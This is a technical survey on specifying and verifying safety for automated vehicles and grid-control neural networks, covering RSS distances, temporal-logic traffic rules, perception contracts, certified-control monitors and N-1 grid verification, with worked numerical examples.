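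The European Commission's stricter rule for automated valet parking has no threshold, so the manufacturer has to control the speed. At the limit of 30 kilometres per hour, a car needs almost 8 metres to stop under the same braking assumptions. If a pedestrian can step out one metre ahead, the car must go no faster than about 8 kilometres per hour.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The regulation requires a car not to hit a braking vehicle ahead, but doesn't specify how far behind it the car should stay. One formula for this distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model developed at Intel's subsidiary Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others.

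Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. A car surrounded by other vehicles on a busy motorway cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. They therefore designed RSS to provide a weaker guarantee, that the car never causes a collision and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. They also wanted the rules to match how people interpret the law, to let the car drive assertively enough not to block traffic, and to be simple enough to verify. If every road user followed the rules, there would be no collisions.

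For two cars in the same lane, the safe distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B)

or zero if this is negative. The rear car drives at speed v₁ and the front car at v₂. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate B, while the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate a for the whole response time ρ and only then brakes at b, the least braking it can guarantee.

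If both cars drive at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is

10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres

It depends heavily on these values:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 22 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 27 m |
| The response takes 1 second | 36 m |
| The rear car can guarantee only 4 m/s² | 40 m |
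| The rear car can guarantee only 3 m/s² | 59 m |

While the distance is safe, the rear car may accelerate or brake freely within its limits. When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must start braking at b or harder within ρ seconds, which RSS calls a proper response in this situation.

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that this rule prevents collisions between two cars in one lane. Their invariant is that if the rear car brakes at b and the front car brakes at B, the rear car's stopping point is never beyond the front car's. They also proved that specific controllers stay within the rule and translated them into Python while preserving the proof.

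The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than B, but a car that hits a stationary lorry can stop almost instantly. Even if the rear car merely holds its speed during the response time, it needs 43.3 metres to stop, so 22 metres is not enough. The model also leaves out the effects of bends because it measures positions along the lane.

When two cars approach each other on a narrow road, RSS makes both responsible for braking. With the values above and both cars at 10 metres per second, the formula gives a safe distance of about 31 metres. If the other driver keeps going, the cars still collide, but RSS does not count the automated car as the cause.

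A car can comply with RSS and still have a collision that the EU cut-in rule requires it to avoid. In the earlier example, a vehicle cuts in 28 metres ahead while the automated car is closing at 60 kilometres per hour. The EU regulation requires the car to avoid a collision. Under RSS, with a response time of half a second, the car may hold its speed for that long before braking, so it needs 31.5 metres and hits the other vehicle. A manufacturer that wants to use an RSS proof in an EU application therefore has to choose a shorter response time or prove the cut-in rule separately.

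### Choosing the assumptions about others

The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 lists which assumptions a safety model for automated driving must make about other road users, such as how hard the car in front may brake. The assumptions should cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour, but the standard does not give their values. Two manufacturers can therefore both follow it while one assumes braking of 8 metres per second squared and the other 10. In the example above, that difference changes the safe distance by 5 metres.

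In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast examined how RSS works under real conditions. Weast worked at Intel, whose subsidiary Mobileye had proposed RSS. They pointed out that braking depends on the road surface, slopes, bends and the condition of the vehicle, and that these can change during a manoeuvre. The front car might brake on dry asphalt while the car behind it reaches wet leaves. If the rear car can then brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the safe distance in the table rises from 22 metres to 59.

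A car that always allows for such a patch would be safe but hard to use in dense traffic. Other drivers would keep moving into the 59-metre gap, and each time the car would have to fall back again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately left the values in RSS open for developers and regulators to agree on, and a car could use a longer distance in rain than in sunshine. Neither measure helps with a slippery patch that the car cannot detect in advance, so somebody still has to decide how much of this risk is acceptable.

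Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula. It compares where the two cars would stop, but they can collide before reaching those points. If the rear car brakes harder than the front one, it can hit the front car before its own brakes have taken effect, even though its stopping point would be behind the front car's. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover such cases.

Strauss and Mitsch exclude the problem by assuming that b is smaller than B. This is sensible because B is an upper limit on the front car's braking, not a measurement of it. If the vehicle in front is a lorry that can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, an engineer can still keep B at 8, which makes the safe distance longer than necessary but keeps the proof valid.

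### Writing traffic rules in temporal logic

A specification of the form "never crash" is too simple for traffic, as Fainekos (2023), in *Testing “it” in an open world assumption*, argues in a talk. It blames the car for every crash, including those in which another driver runs into it. Engineers need to add an "unless", and RSS provides one. In signal temporal logic, the rule for following another car has roughly this form:

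always ((distance safe now and unsafe at the next sample) → proper response from the next sample)

The proper response limits the car's acceleration to at most a during the first ρ seconds, then requires it to brake at b or harder. Both requirements end as soon as the distance is safe again.

On a road with several lanes, the formula must also include a safe sideways distance. A car driving alongside another is too close lengthwise, but this is harmless as long as it is far enough away sideways. The situation becomes dangerous only when both distances are unsafe, and the required response depends on which became unsafe last. The automated car has to stop its sideways movement if the cars have drifted together sideways, or brake if it has caught up with a car already in its path.

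Ordinary traffic rules vary in how well they suit this language. The EU regulation requires a car to switch off its indicator after a lane change, for which an engineer could write

always (lane change complete → eventually[0, 1 s] indicator off)

The engineer has to supply the one second, but little depends on it. The same regulation requires a car that leaves a motorway to move into the exit lane "without undue delay". A first attempt might be

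always ((exit lane open and gap safe) → eventually[0, T] lane change complete)

No single value of T is right. If T is 5 seconds, a car that waits 6 seconds for a motorcycle to pass breaks the rule. If T is 30 seconds, a car can satisfy the formula and still miss the exit. A human driver does not need a number because a police officer or a court can judge afterwards whether the delay was reasonable, but verification requires one in advance. The engineer could derive T from recordings of careful drivers and let it vary with the traffic, but an authority might not accept that interpretation of the law.

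*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) approaches this through deontic logic, which has symbols for what is obligatory and what is permitted. In this reading, RSS permits a car to drive assertively and obliges it not to drive aggressively. According to the paper, the line between the two depends on what a particular society accepts. Engineers can use the logic to work out the consequences of their rules and find contradictions between them, but not to determine where that line is.

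### Searching for violations of RSS

A formal specification is useful even without a proof, because a computer can check simulated drives against it. In *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020) simulated a car with cameras, radar and lidar on a straight, three-lane highway with two other cars. They ran 1,000 10-second scenarios in which the other cars manoeuvred at random, and checked each scenario against RSS and a simple rule that the car must not get too close to the others.

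| Result | Number of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Satisfied both rules | 387 |
| Broke both rules | 210 |
| Broke only the simple distance rule | 384 |
| Broke only RSS | 19 |

In the 19 scenarios in the last row, the car behaved dangerously but did not collide, so a test that checks only for collisions would have passed them. The RSS violations also showed what the car had done wrong. In 135 of the 229 scenarios with RSS violations, the car's worst violation was moving or accelerating sideways when it should not have. In one of the others, the car accelerated too hard in the half-second before it started to brake for a vehicle ahead.

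Hekmatnejad and colleagues regard the 384 scenarios that broke only the distance rule as meaningless for testing, because the car had responded properly. That is too generous if the car has to meet the EU regulation, since some could be cut-ins above the regulation's threshold, where the car must avoid a collision even if the other driver caused the danger.

They also used an optimiser, a program that changes each new scenario to make the violation worse. It found violations in 980 of 1,000 scenarios when searching for violations of the distance rule, and in 58 of 350 (about 17%) when searching for violations of RSS, compared with 23% of random scenarios for RSS. These percentages give no evidence that the optimiser is better than random sampling, but they don't rule it out, because it looks for the worst violation rather than as many as possible.

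As printed, this experiment's formula for the distance rule counts a violation only if the car is too close to both other cars at once, so a crash with one of them while the other is far away would satisfy the formula. The program may have used a correct version, but a reader who checks only the formula's name would not notice the error.

The RSS values are also odd. Hekmatnejad and colleagues set the rear car's guaranteed braking to 4 metres per second squared and the maximum braking to 2.5, a combination that Strauss and Mitsch exclude. If both cars drive at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), the usual formula then gives a safe distance of zero. Two cars that are almost touching would count as safe, although they would collide as soon as the front one braked. The researchers note that they chose the values for demonstration and that the values may not be realistic.

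### A neural network on the highway

A proof about a neural network needs a rule like RSS and a check that the network obeys it. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) tried this in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, for a case study set by a formal methods conference. In the case study, a network controls a car on a highway by choosing whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate.

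Their model contains the automated car and one other car in a single lane. The other car may change its acceleration at any time, within fixed limits. The automated car reacts at least once every T seconds, and its braking force may vary between a guaranteed minimum and a maximum. The model is much closer to real traffic than the cruise-control example of Teuber and colleagues, in which the car in front never brakes.

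The researchers used KeYmaera X to prove a control envelope safe for unlimited time. When the automated car is behind, it must be able to stop short of the other car's stopping point even if it doesn't start braking until the next control cycle. If the car accelerates at its maximum rate until then, the required distance is the RSS distance plus a car length. If it accelerates less, it may drive closer. With the values used earlier, a car that holds its speed needs 18.3 metres plus a car length, instead of 22 metres plus a car length.

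They also proved an envelope for when the automated car is in front. The car avoids a rear-end collision by accelerating away, which works because the model assumes that nobody exceeds a certain speed. Under RSS, the driver behind would be responsible for avoiding this collision. The two proofs are separate, and neither covers a car that must brake for one vehicle while another approaches from behind.

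The case study came with networks that others had already trained, but the proof did not apply to them. In the written description, "brake" means that the car slows down, but in the simulator it lowered the car's target speed by 5. A car driving at 10 with a target of 20 would "brake" to a target of 15 and so speed up. Prebet and colleagues changed this setting and trained a network of their own.

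They then used the verifier NCubeV (the N3V of Teuber and colleagues) to check whether the network stays within the envelope when it drives behind another car. After 3.6 hours, the verifier had found almost 15,000 input regions where the network gives unsafe commands. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop.

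Much of this is due to the simulator, in which cars in front hardly ever braked hard, so the network had little opportunity to learn how to respond. The automated car's brakes also always worked at full force in the simulator, although the written description allowed for weaker braking. In 1,000 further simulations with an emergency stop and the weakest permitted brakes, the network crashed 996 times. When the researchers added a monitor that overrode unsafe commands, the car never crashed.

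For a second attempt, they used a smaller network with two layers of 16 units. During training, the other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in every control cycle. The network had no crashes in 1,000 simulations in which the car in front braked hard, but the verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours, and simulations that started from them led to thousands of crashes.

In 221 of these cases, the car crashed in the simulator even when it made an emergency stop, which is impossible according to the proof. The simulator moves the cars forward in small time steps and ignores what happens within each step, so its stopping distances are slightly wrong. When the researchers made the steps smaller, the emergency-stop crashes disappeared, but in almost all cases the car still crashed when the network controlled it.

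When their model and the simulator differed, Prebet and colleagues generally treated the model as correct, but they acknowledge that the reverse can be true. They could settle most of the differences using a written description. Without one, an engineer cannot tell whether to change the simulator or prove something else. Neither the proof nor the simulations establish that the real car behaves like the model or the simulator.

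The check of the second network also assumed that every car further ahead drives faster than the one behind it. This prevents the car in front from hitting another car and stopping abruptly, so the specification excludes pile-ups.

### What can happen after a collision

All the specifications above deal with whether two road users touch. An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows why that is not enough. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but also hit her, and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres and reaching around 11 kilometres per hour. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month, and in November the company recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responds after a collision.

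Suppose the specification required the car to avoid every collision that braking can prevent. If the pedestrian landed too close for the car to stop, the specification would not cover the collision or anything that followed. An unsafe set that contains only the first contact also fails to cover the dragging, because the car breaks the requirement when it touches the pedestrian and dragging her does not break it further.

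The engineer therefore needs a second claim whose starting set contains the states just after an impact. Its unsafe set would include every state in which the car moves while a person is under it or in contact with it. Because the car needs some time to stop, the requirement could be

always (contact with a person → eventually[0, 2 s] (speed = 0 until someone confirms that the person is clear))

The two-second figure is invented. To obey this rule, the car also has to detect that it has hit a person and locate that person. The Cruise car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact.

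Pulling over is normally a safety measure, and the EU regulation defines its goal as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A car stopped at the kerb with its hazard lights on meets that definition even if it dragged someone there. The specification therefore has to cover how the car reaches the safe state as well as the state itself.

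## Why camera and sensor networks are hard to specify

Rules about cut-ins and following distances use positions and speeds, but a camera supplies millions of colour values. To prove that a network detects every visible pedestrian, an engineer would first have to define the set of images in which a pedestrian is visible. Nobody can define this set, because the pedestrian may be near or far, in a raincoat or a costume, or half hidden by a van, and no known formula over the pixels separates these images from pictures of a statue. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) notes that developers use machine learning for perception because they have no short, explicit rule for it.

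The labelled training examples do not close this gap, because each gives the right answer for only one image.

### What local robustness proves

Local robustness is a property that engineers can state without defining a pedestrian. They choose an image x₀ and a small number ε, and require

N(x) = N(x₀) for every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where xᵢ is the i-th colour value and N(x) is the network's answer. If colour values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, the proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look the same to a human. It shows that slight sensor noise or tampering within this limit cannot change the answer.

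The proof does not show that the network's answer is right. If the network misses the pedestrian in x₀, the proof establishes that it misses her in all the neighbouring images too. The proof also doesn't cover an image in which she stands one metre further left, because moving her changes some pixels too much. If her coat has a pixel value of 40 and the road behind her 180, those pixels change by 140.

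A larger ε does not solve this. In fog, the pedestrian's coat might be only 10 darker than the road. An ε of 5 would then permit an image in which the coat is 5 brighter and the road 5 darker, so the two match and the property requires the network to detect a pedestrian nobody could see.

Rueß and Burton also define global resilience, which requires local robustness around every possible input. If the answers have to be exactly equal, the network must give the same answer for every image, because small steps can turn any image into any other. Such a network would be useless. Their definition also allows answers that are only similar, which suits a distance estimate better than a choice between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian".

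### Describing the scene and generating the images

An engineer can describe the scene instead of the pixels and use a mathematical model to generate the sensor data. The input set then contains all the sensor data the model can produce from the permitted scenes.

For lidar in a simple space, geometry can provide an exact model of the sensor. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) considered a robot among obstacles with straight edges. Each laser beam measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in its direction. They divided the space into regions where the network's inputs, calculated from these distances, are linear functions of the robot's position. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, so a solver can analyse the sensor and the network together. However, the method requires a lidar that always faces the same way and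 a complete map of the obstacles, so even a snowflake in front of a beam violates the model.

Cameras need a more complicated model. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe Scenic, a language for specifying the positions and behaviour of objects. They used it to define a scenario in which a pedestrian hesitates while crossing the road, and found several dozen safety violations in more than 1,000 simulations. When they repeated selected cases on a test track with a real car and a dummy, several runs were unsafe and one ended in a collision, though the car's path differed significantly from the simulated one. This method tests a car but does not prove it safe, and Fremont and colleagues say that existing proof methods do not scale to complex perception networks.

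To make a proof possible, researchers replace the camera with a small neural network that generates images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies this to emergency braking. The generator receives the car's distance from a stationary obstacle and produces a 32-by-32-pixel image. One network estimates the distance from the image, and another uses that estimate and the car's true speed to choose how hard to brake, 20 times a second. The verifier has to show that the car stops in time for every image the generator can produce.

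They divided the starting distances (up to 60 metres) and speeds (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells and used two image generators. The greyscale generator is a generative adversarial network (GAN) that other researchers had trained to imitate the simulator's pictures. The colour generator is their own "world model". Its variable inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so an engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers.

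| Generator | Similarity to the simulator's images (1 = identical) | Cells proved safe | Cells refuted | Cells undecided | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

An earlier method had left 38% of the greyscale cells undecided. But the complete result was obtained with the generator that produces less accurate images. The researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided colour cells. They had also replaced the benchmark's original perception network, which uses attention, with a type that is easier to verify.

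The network also affects the outcome in fewer cells than the table suggests. The modelled car brakes at up to 7.93 metres per second squared, so no network could stop it in time from about 32% of the starting states. It slows by 2.53 metres per second squared even without braking, so it stops in time from about another 39% whatever the network does. The network therefore affects whether the car stops in time from only about 30% of the starting states.

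Akinwande and colleagues trained their world model on simulated images, and they acknowledge that there is no formal guarantee that it matches a real camera. If the model never produces an image of low sun reflected from a wet road, the proof doesn't cover that case.

### Limiting the perception error

A perception contract specifies which estimates the perception network may produce for each true state, such as distances at most 10% too long, so that the proof can leave out the images. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) gives two conditions. The real network's estimates must always stay within the contract (conformance), and the controller must keep the car safe for every estimate the contract permits (correctness).

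The braking car needs 43.3 metres to stop if it holds its speed for one more control cycle. An estimate of 43.3 metres that is 10% too long means a true distance of only 39.4, so the car would hit the obstacle. It may therefore hold its speed only if the estimate is at least

43.3 × 1.1 = 47.6 metres

The network that brakes at an estimate of 50 metres satisfies this and tolerates overestimates of up to about 15% (50/43.3 − 1). If the estimate is 20% too long, a reading just above 50 metres means a true distance of about 41.7 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 16 kilometres per hour.

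Rueß and Burton recommend working out the permitted error in this way, from what the controller needs. The calculation proves correctness, but conformance depends on the camera, the network and the weather. Engineers usually check it by comparing estimates with measured distances. If they test 3,000 independent images and no estimate is more than 10% too long, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of such images break the limit. At two readings a second, that still allows about seven violations an hour. These may also come in quick succession, because images taken in the same fog tend to cause similar errors. The safety guarantee therefore has all the weaknesses of the statistical testing it relies on.

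A contract can also help the car while driving. If estimates may be wrong by up to 10% of the true distance in either direction, a reading of 50 metres means the true distance is between 45.5 and 55.6 metres. The planner can then assume 45.5, the most dangerous value. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) proposes a learned function that gives the controller an error bound for each estimate.

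Miao and colleagues tested this approach on simulated cruise control in different weather, with existing networks for detecting vehicles and lanes. Choosing the riskiest possible state prevented the violation in 33 of the 45 scenarios where the original system was unsafe, and increased driving time by only 2.8% on average. They attribute the 12 failures to the true state lying outside the range they had learned from data.

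Engineers can restrict a contract to conditions in which it holds. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does this for an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. The method can also find conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as low sun. A car relying on such a contract then needs a reliable way to recognise those conditions.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) deals with moving a system to a new environment. It estimates ranges for the probabilities of perception errors and calculates the worst-case risk within those ranges. It then uses data from the new environment to estimate how likely the error probabilities there are to fall within the same ranges. The result might be 90% confidence that at least 99% of runs are safe. If the new data fit poorly,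 the confidence falls, whereas a fixed error limit would not reflect the poor fit. The method requires data from the new environment, and the paper tests it only on a synthetic example and a toy problem in which a car must climb a hill.

### Rules about objects and internal features

A property is much easier to state when it applies to data already extracted from the camera images. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, describe a network that chooses which vehicle an adaptive cruise control should follow. Another network first draws a box around each vehicle in the image and passes up to ten boxes to the choosing network. If there are only eight, the choosing network must not pick box nine or ten. An engineer can write this rule as linear constraints and check it with an ordinary verifier. But the proof doesn't cover errors in the first network, so it would still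 hold if that network had missed the nearest lorry.

A similar approach defines the property using values inside the perception network. Suppose a small classifier can tell from an inner layer whether the road bends to the right. The engineer could try to prove that the network never steers sharply left when the classifier reports a right bend. The engineer then doesn't have to describe the bend in pixels, but the classifier can be wrong, in which case the proof covers the wrong images. The verifier may also find a counterexample made of internal values that no real image produces.

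Cheng and colleagues' toolkit can record which of a network's units are active for the training images and warn when a new image produces an unfamiliar pattern. A warning means the training data offer little support for the network's decision, but a familiar pattern does not prove that the decision is right.

### Evidence that a simple program can check

Jackson and colleagues avoid having to define a pedestrian. In their design, before acting, the main driving system must send a small monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, sensor readings that support it and, if necessary, an interpretation such as the position of the lane lines. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the main system can select them but not change them. The monitor checks the certificate, which is much easier than producing it, and blocks the action if the evidence is insufficient.

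A monitor could instead interpret the sensor data itself, but Jackson and colleagues doubt that such a monitor could be simple enough to verify while also preventing collisions in a wide range of conditions and braking only when necessary. For example, a monitor that brakes when more than 10% of the laser points are too close would miss a motorcycle that accounts for a smaller share of the points, and heavy snow could make it brake unnecessarily.

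In their main example, the car wants to continue straight ahead in snow. The main system removes the laser points that it attributes to snowflakes and submits others. The monitor checks that

- no submitted point is closer than the car's stopping distance
- the points extend across the full width and height of the lane ahead
- the gaps between neighbouring points stay within set limits.

Suppose the points are at most 20 centimetres apart horizontally and 30 vertically. A solid obstacle that is larger than this in both directions and closer than the stopping distance must block at least one beam, producing a point that is too close. If the main system omits such points by mistake, it leaves a gap that is too large. The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code performs these checks correctly, and used a solver to confirm the geometric argument for rows of up to 100 points. The monitor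 has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the main system and its libraries.

The design was tested on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow. The monitor accepted the certificate when the path was clear. It rejected the certificate when the main system was altered to wrongly remove the points on plastic cables, which stood for fallen branches. The experiment did not yet include the signatures.

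The guarantee covers only obstacles that exceed both size limits, so the car could still hit a thin pole. The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The certificate shows only that the path is clear now, so an engineer still needs assumptions about pedestrians who may step into it.

Cameras provide weaker evidence. For lane lines, the monitor checks that the proposed lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and that they match bright edges in the image. On recorded drives with the driver-assistance software openpilot, the monitor caught several errors, but it also rejected a faded line. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for a production car.

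A strip of sunlight on a concrete barrier can also look like a lane line, so the researchers added a check that laser points on the line are at ground level. In a test with one line of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform, the monitor correctly rejected the pair. But it relied on an unverified program to find the ground.

### Networks that go straight from images to a path

An end-to-end driving network may have no variable for the distance to the car ahead and no list of detected vehicles, so an engineer cannot set a maximum error for that distance or write rules about that list.

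A closed-loop proof can cover an end-to-end network if a generator supplies images for every possible position, because the unsafe set does not depend on the network's design. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) takes this approach. But as Akinwande and colleagues point out, its generator produces only one image per state, so the proof leaves out variations in light and weather. Their own generator includes these variations, but their braking system isn't end-to-end, because one component outputs a distance.

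Describing real traffic also takes far more state variables. At 100 intervals per variable, as in the braking proof, ten road users with two position coordinates each would give 10⁴⁰ cells, even without their speeds. Methods that use coarser divisions may need fewer cells, but the generator would still have to produce realistic images of all ten road users.

A monitor like the one in *Certified Control* could check the proposed path without knowing how the network chose it. Some other program would have to select the laser points, and the car would brake unnecessarily whenever that program failed to find enough evidence for a safe path. A car with only cameras cannot use this check, because a single pixel, unlike a laser point, does not show that any part of the road is empty.

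## Specifying unreachable overloads and blackouts for a grid

A neural network for grid operation usually receives numbers, such as the demand in each town, so an engineer can define its inputs without describing an image. Power also flows through a grid according to well-established equations, and most limits are numbers in data sheets or regulations. Researchers have therefore proved properties of these neural networks over their whole range of inputs. Specifying that a blackout cannot happen is harder, because a blackout is a sequence of events and most of these proofs cover a single moment.

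### Limits and equations

| Quantity | Example of a limit | What can happen beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Generator output | 50 to 200 megawatts (MW) | The generator cannot deliver what the plan assumes |
| Flow on a line | 100 MW | The line heats up, sags and may touch a tree |
| Voltage | 360 to 420 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt line | Equipment suffers damage or disconnects itself |
| Frequency | Within 0.8 hertz of 50 hertz, even just after a fault | Generators disconnect |

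The voltage and frequency figures are the usual ones for continental Europe under Regulation 2017/1485.

A grid model consists of buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect, and the lines between them. The simplest common model is DC power flow, which describes alternating current despite its name. The flow from bus i to bus j is

f = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / x

where x is the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. The voltage angle θ is how far the voltage wave at a bus runs ahead of a reference wave. Power must also balance at every bus. Solving these equations gives all the line flows at once:

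f = Φ(g − d)

Here g lists the generation at each bus, d lists the demand, and Φ is a table of coefficients that depends only on which lines are in service. Because the formula is linear, an ordinary verifier can analyse it together with a ReLU network that chooses g.

AC power flow is more accurate. For a line without losses, the flow is

f = VᵢVⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) / x

where V is the voltage as a multiple of its nominal value. The DC model replaces the sine with the angle itself, which causes an error of about 0.5% at 10 degrees and almost 5% at 30 degrees. It also sets every V to 1. No state of a DC model has too high a voltage, so overvoltage is unreachable by assumption. The model also leaves out reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without delivering energy but raises or lowers the voltage.

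### The N-1 criterion as a formula

Suppose two identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, run side by side from a power station to a city. At a total of 150 MW, each carries 75 MW and the grid is within its limits. If one line fails, the other has to carry all 150 MW, which is 50% more than its rating. If its protection then disconnects it, the city loses its supply. The N-1 criterion therefore limits the total to 100 MW, although the two lines together could carry 200 MW.

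Parallel lines often share power unequally. Two such lines have the same angle difference, so if one has twice the reactance of the other, it carries half as much power. The line with the lower reactance then reaches its 100 MW rating when the total is 150 MW, but the N-1 limit is still 100 MW.

For a neural network N that sets the generators, the requirement for line failures is

|Φ_c(N(d) − d)| ≤ F for every demand d in D and every outage c in C

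where Φ_c contains the coefficients without the failed line and F lists the line ratings. The failure of a generator changes the generation instead, so the specification also has to state which other generators make up for it. A standard test grid with 118 buses has 186 lines. Each of its 186 possible line failures leaves 185 flows to check, or 34,410 in total, and each of them must stay within its limit for every demand in D.

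A line heats up gradually, so operators can often tolerate an overload for a short time. Suppose the surviving line in the example may carry 150 MW for up to 30 minutes. The operator can then transfer 150 MW in normal operation and reduce the flow after a failure. If the generators can shift 2 MW a minute, the flow returns to 100 MW in 25 minutes. At 1.5 MW a minute, this takes 33 minutes, which is longer than the limit allows.

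NERC's 30-minute rule has this form. Its standard TOP-001 forbids a transmission operator to exceed certain limits for a continuous period longer than Tᵥ. Each limit has its own Tᵥ, which may be at most 30 minutes. In signal temporal logic, the rule for a flow limit is

always (eventually[0, Tᵥ] (flow ≤ limit))

This is equivalent to the simple formula above for the 30-minute deadline, so brief dips below the limit are enough to comply with NERC's wording too.

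### Networks that label grid states as secure

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, analysed neural networks that classify simulated grid states as secure or insecure under the N-1 criterion. The table shows results for four of them:

| Grid and model | Line failures considered | Test accuracy | Insecure test states labelled secure |
|---|---|---|---|
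| 9 buses, DC | 6 | 97.8% | 15 of 1,174 |
| 162 buses, DC | 24 | 99.4% | 11 of 1,493 |
| 14 buses, AC, with a check that small oscillations die out | All lines except two | 99.8% | 0 of 1,485 |
| 162 buses, AC, with uncertain demand and wind | 5 | 90.5% | 609 of 13,944 |

The accuracy for the 14-bus grid is less impressive than it looks, because 99% of its test states are insecure.

The verifier can calculate the largest box around a given state in which the network's label stays the same. For the 162-bus DC grid, the researchers scaled each of the 17 inputs to run from 0 to 1 and started from zero generation, which is insecure. A conventional calculation showed that every state is insecure as long as no input exceeds 0.662. The neural network, which has four layers of 100 units, is guaranteed to label states insecure only up to 0.652. The network must therefore mislabel as secure at least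 one insecure state whose largest input is between these two values.

This calculation took 22 seconds for a version of the network in which 80% of the weights are zero, but the solver had not produced an answer after 50 minutes for a version without this restriction. The result also depended on how the researchers described the inputs. One generator has to cover the difference between demand and all other generation. When the researchers left out that generator's limits, the verifier included states that cannot occur, and the guaranteed box shrank to 0.594.

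The researchers also looked for adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the network mislabels them. On a grid, a few more megawatts can overload a line and change the correct label, whereas a slight change to a photograph should not. They therefore had to calculate the correct label of each changed state with conventional software, which is not possible for camera images. On the 162-bus DC grid, they allowed each input to change by up to 10% of its range and found adversarial examples for 129 of 3,000 test states. On the 9-bus grid, they added 1,152 adversarial examples to the training data, and accuracy on separate test data rose from 97.8% to 99.5%.

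### The worst violation over a range of demand

For a neural network that solves optimal power flow (OPF), an engineer can also ask how badly it can break a limit. The worst-case violation of a line's rating is

ν = max over d in D of max(0, |f(d)| − F)

where f(d) is the flow that results from the neural network's decision. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, calculated such values with the DC model on grids with up to 300 buses. Their neural networks have three layers of 50 units. Each load may vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The table compares the worst violations among 100,000 sampled demands with the calculated worst case for the whole range, both averaged over five trained networks per grid:

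| Grid | Maximum load | Generator limits: sampled | Generator limits: calculated | Line limits: sampled | Line limits: calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 6,254 MW | 52 MW | 271 MW | 37 MW | 120 MW |
| 57 buses | 1,251 MW | 4 MW | 24 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 118 buses | 4,242 MW | 149 MW | 998 MW | 16 MW | 511 MW |
| 162 buses | 7,239 MW | 228 MW | 1,563 MW | 180 MW | 974 MW |
| 300 buses | 23,526 MW | 475 MW | 3,659 MW | 693 MW | 3,449 MW |

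For the 57-bus grid, the researchers showed that no permitted demand overloads a line, as long as all lines are in service and the DC model is accurate enough. This is the guarantee a specification needs to provide. On the 118-bus grid, the worst overload is 33 times as large as the largest in the samples. The calculations took about five minutes per neural network on a laptop.

Venzke and colleagues describe these guarantees as exact. However, to save time, they assumed that any unit that was always positive or always zero in the sampled data would stay that way for every demand. They made this assumption for more than half of the units. If one of these units behaves differently for some other demand, the true worst case could be larger than the calculated one.

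In about half of the networks, the largest generator violation occurred at the slack generator, which covers the difference between demand and the other generators' output. Small errors add up there. If 50 generators each produce 10 MW too little, the slack generator has to supply an extra 500 MW.

The worst cases lie at the edges of the permitted demand, and the researchers could reduce them by training the network on a wider range of demand than it would face in use. An engineer could also exclude unlikely combinations from D, such as one suburb at 60% of its maximum while the next is at 100%. The proof would then depend on evidence that these combinations do not occur.

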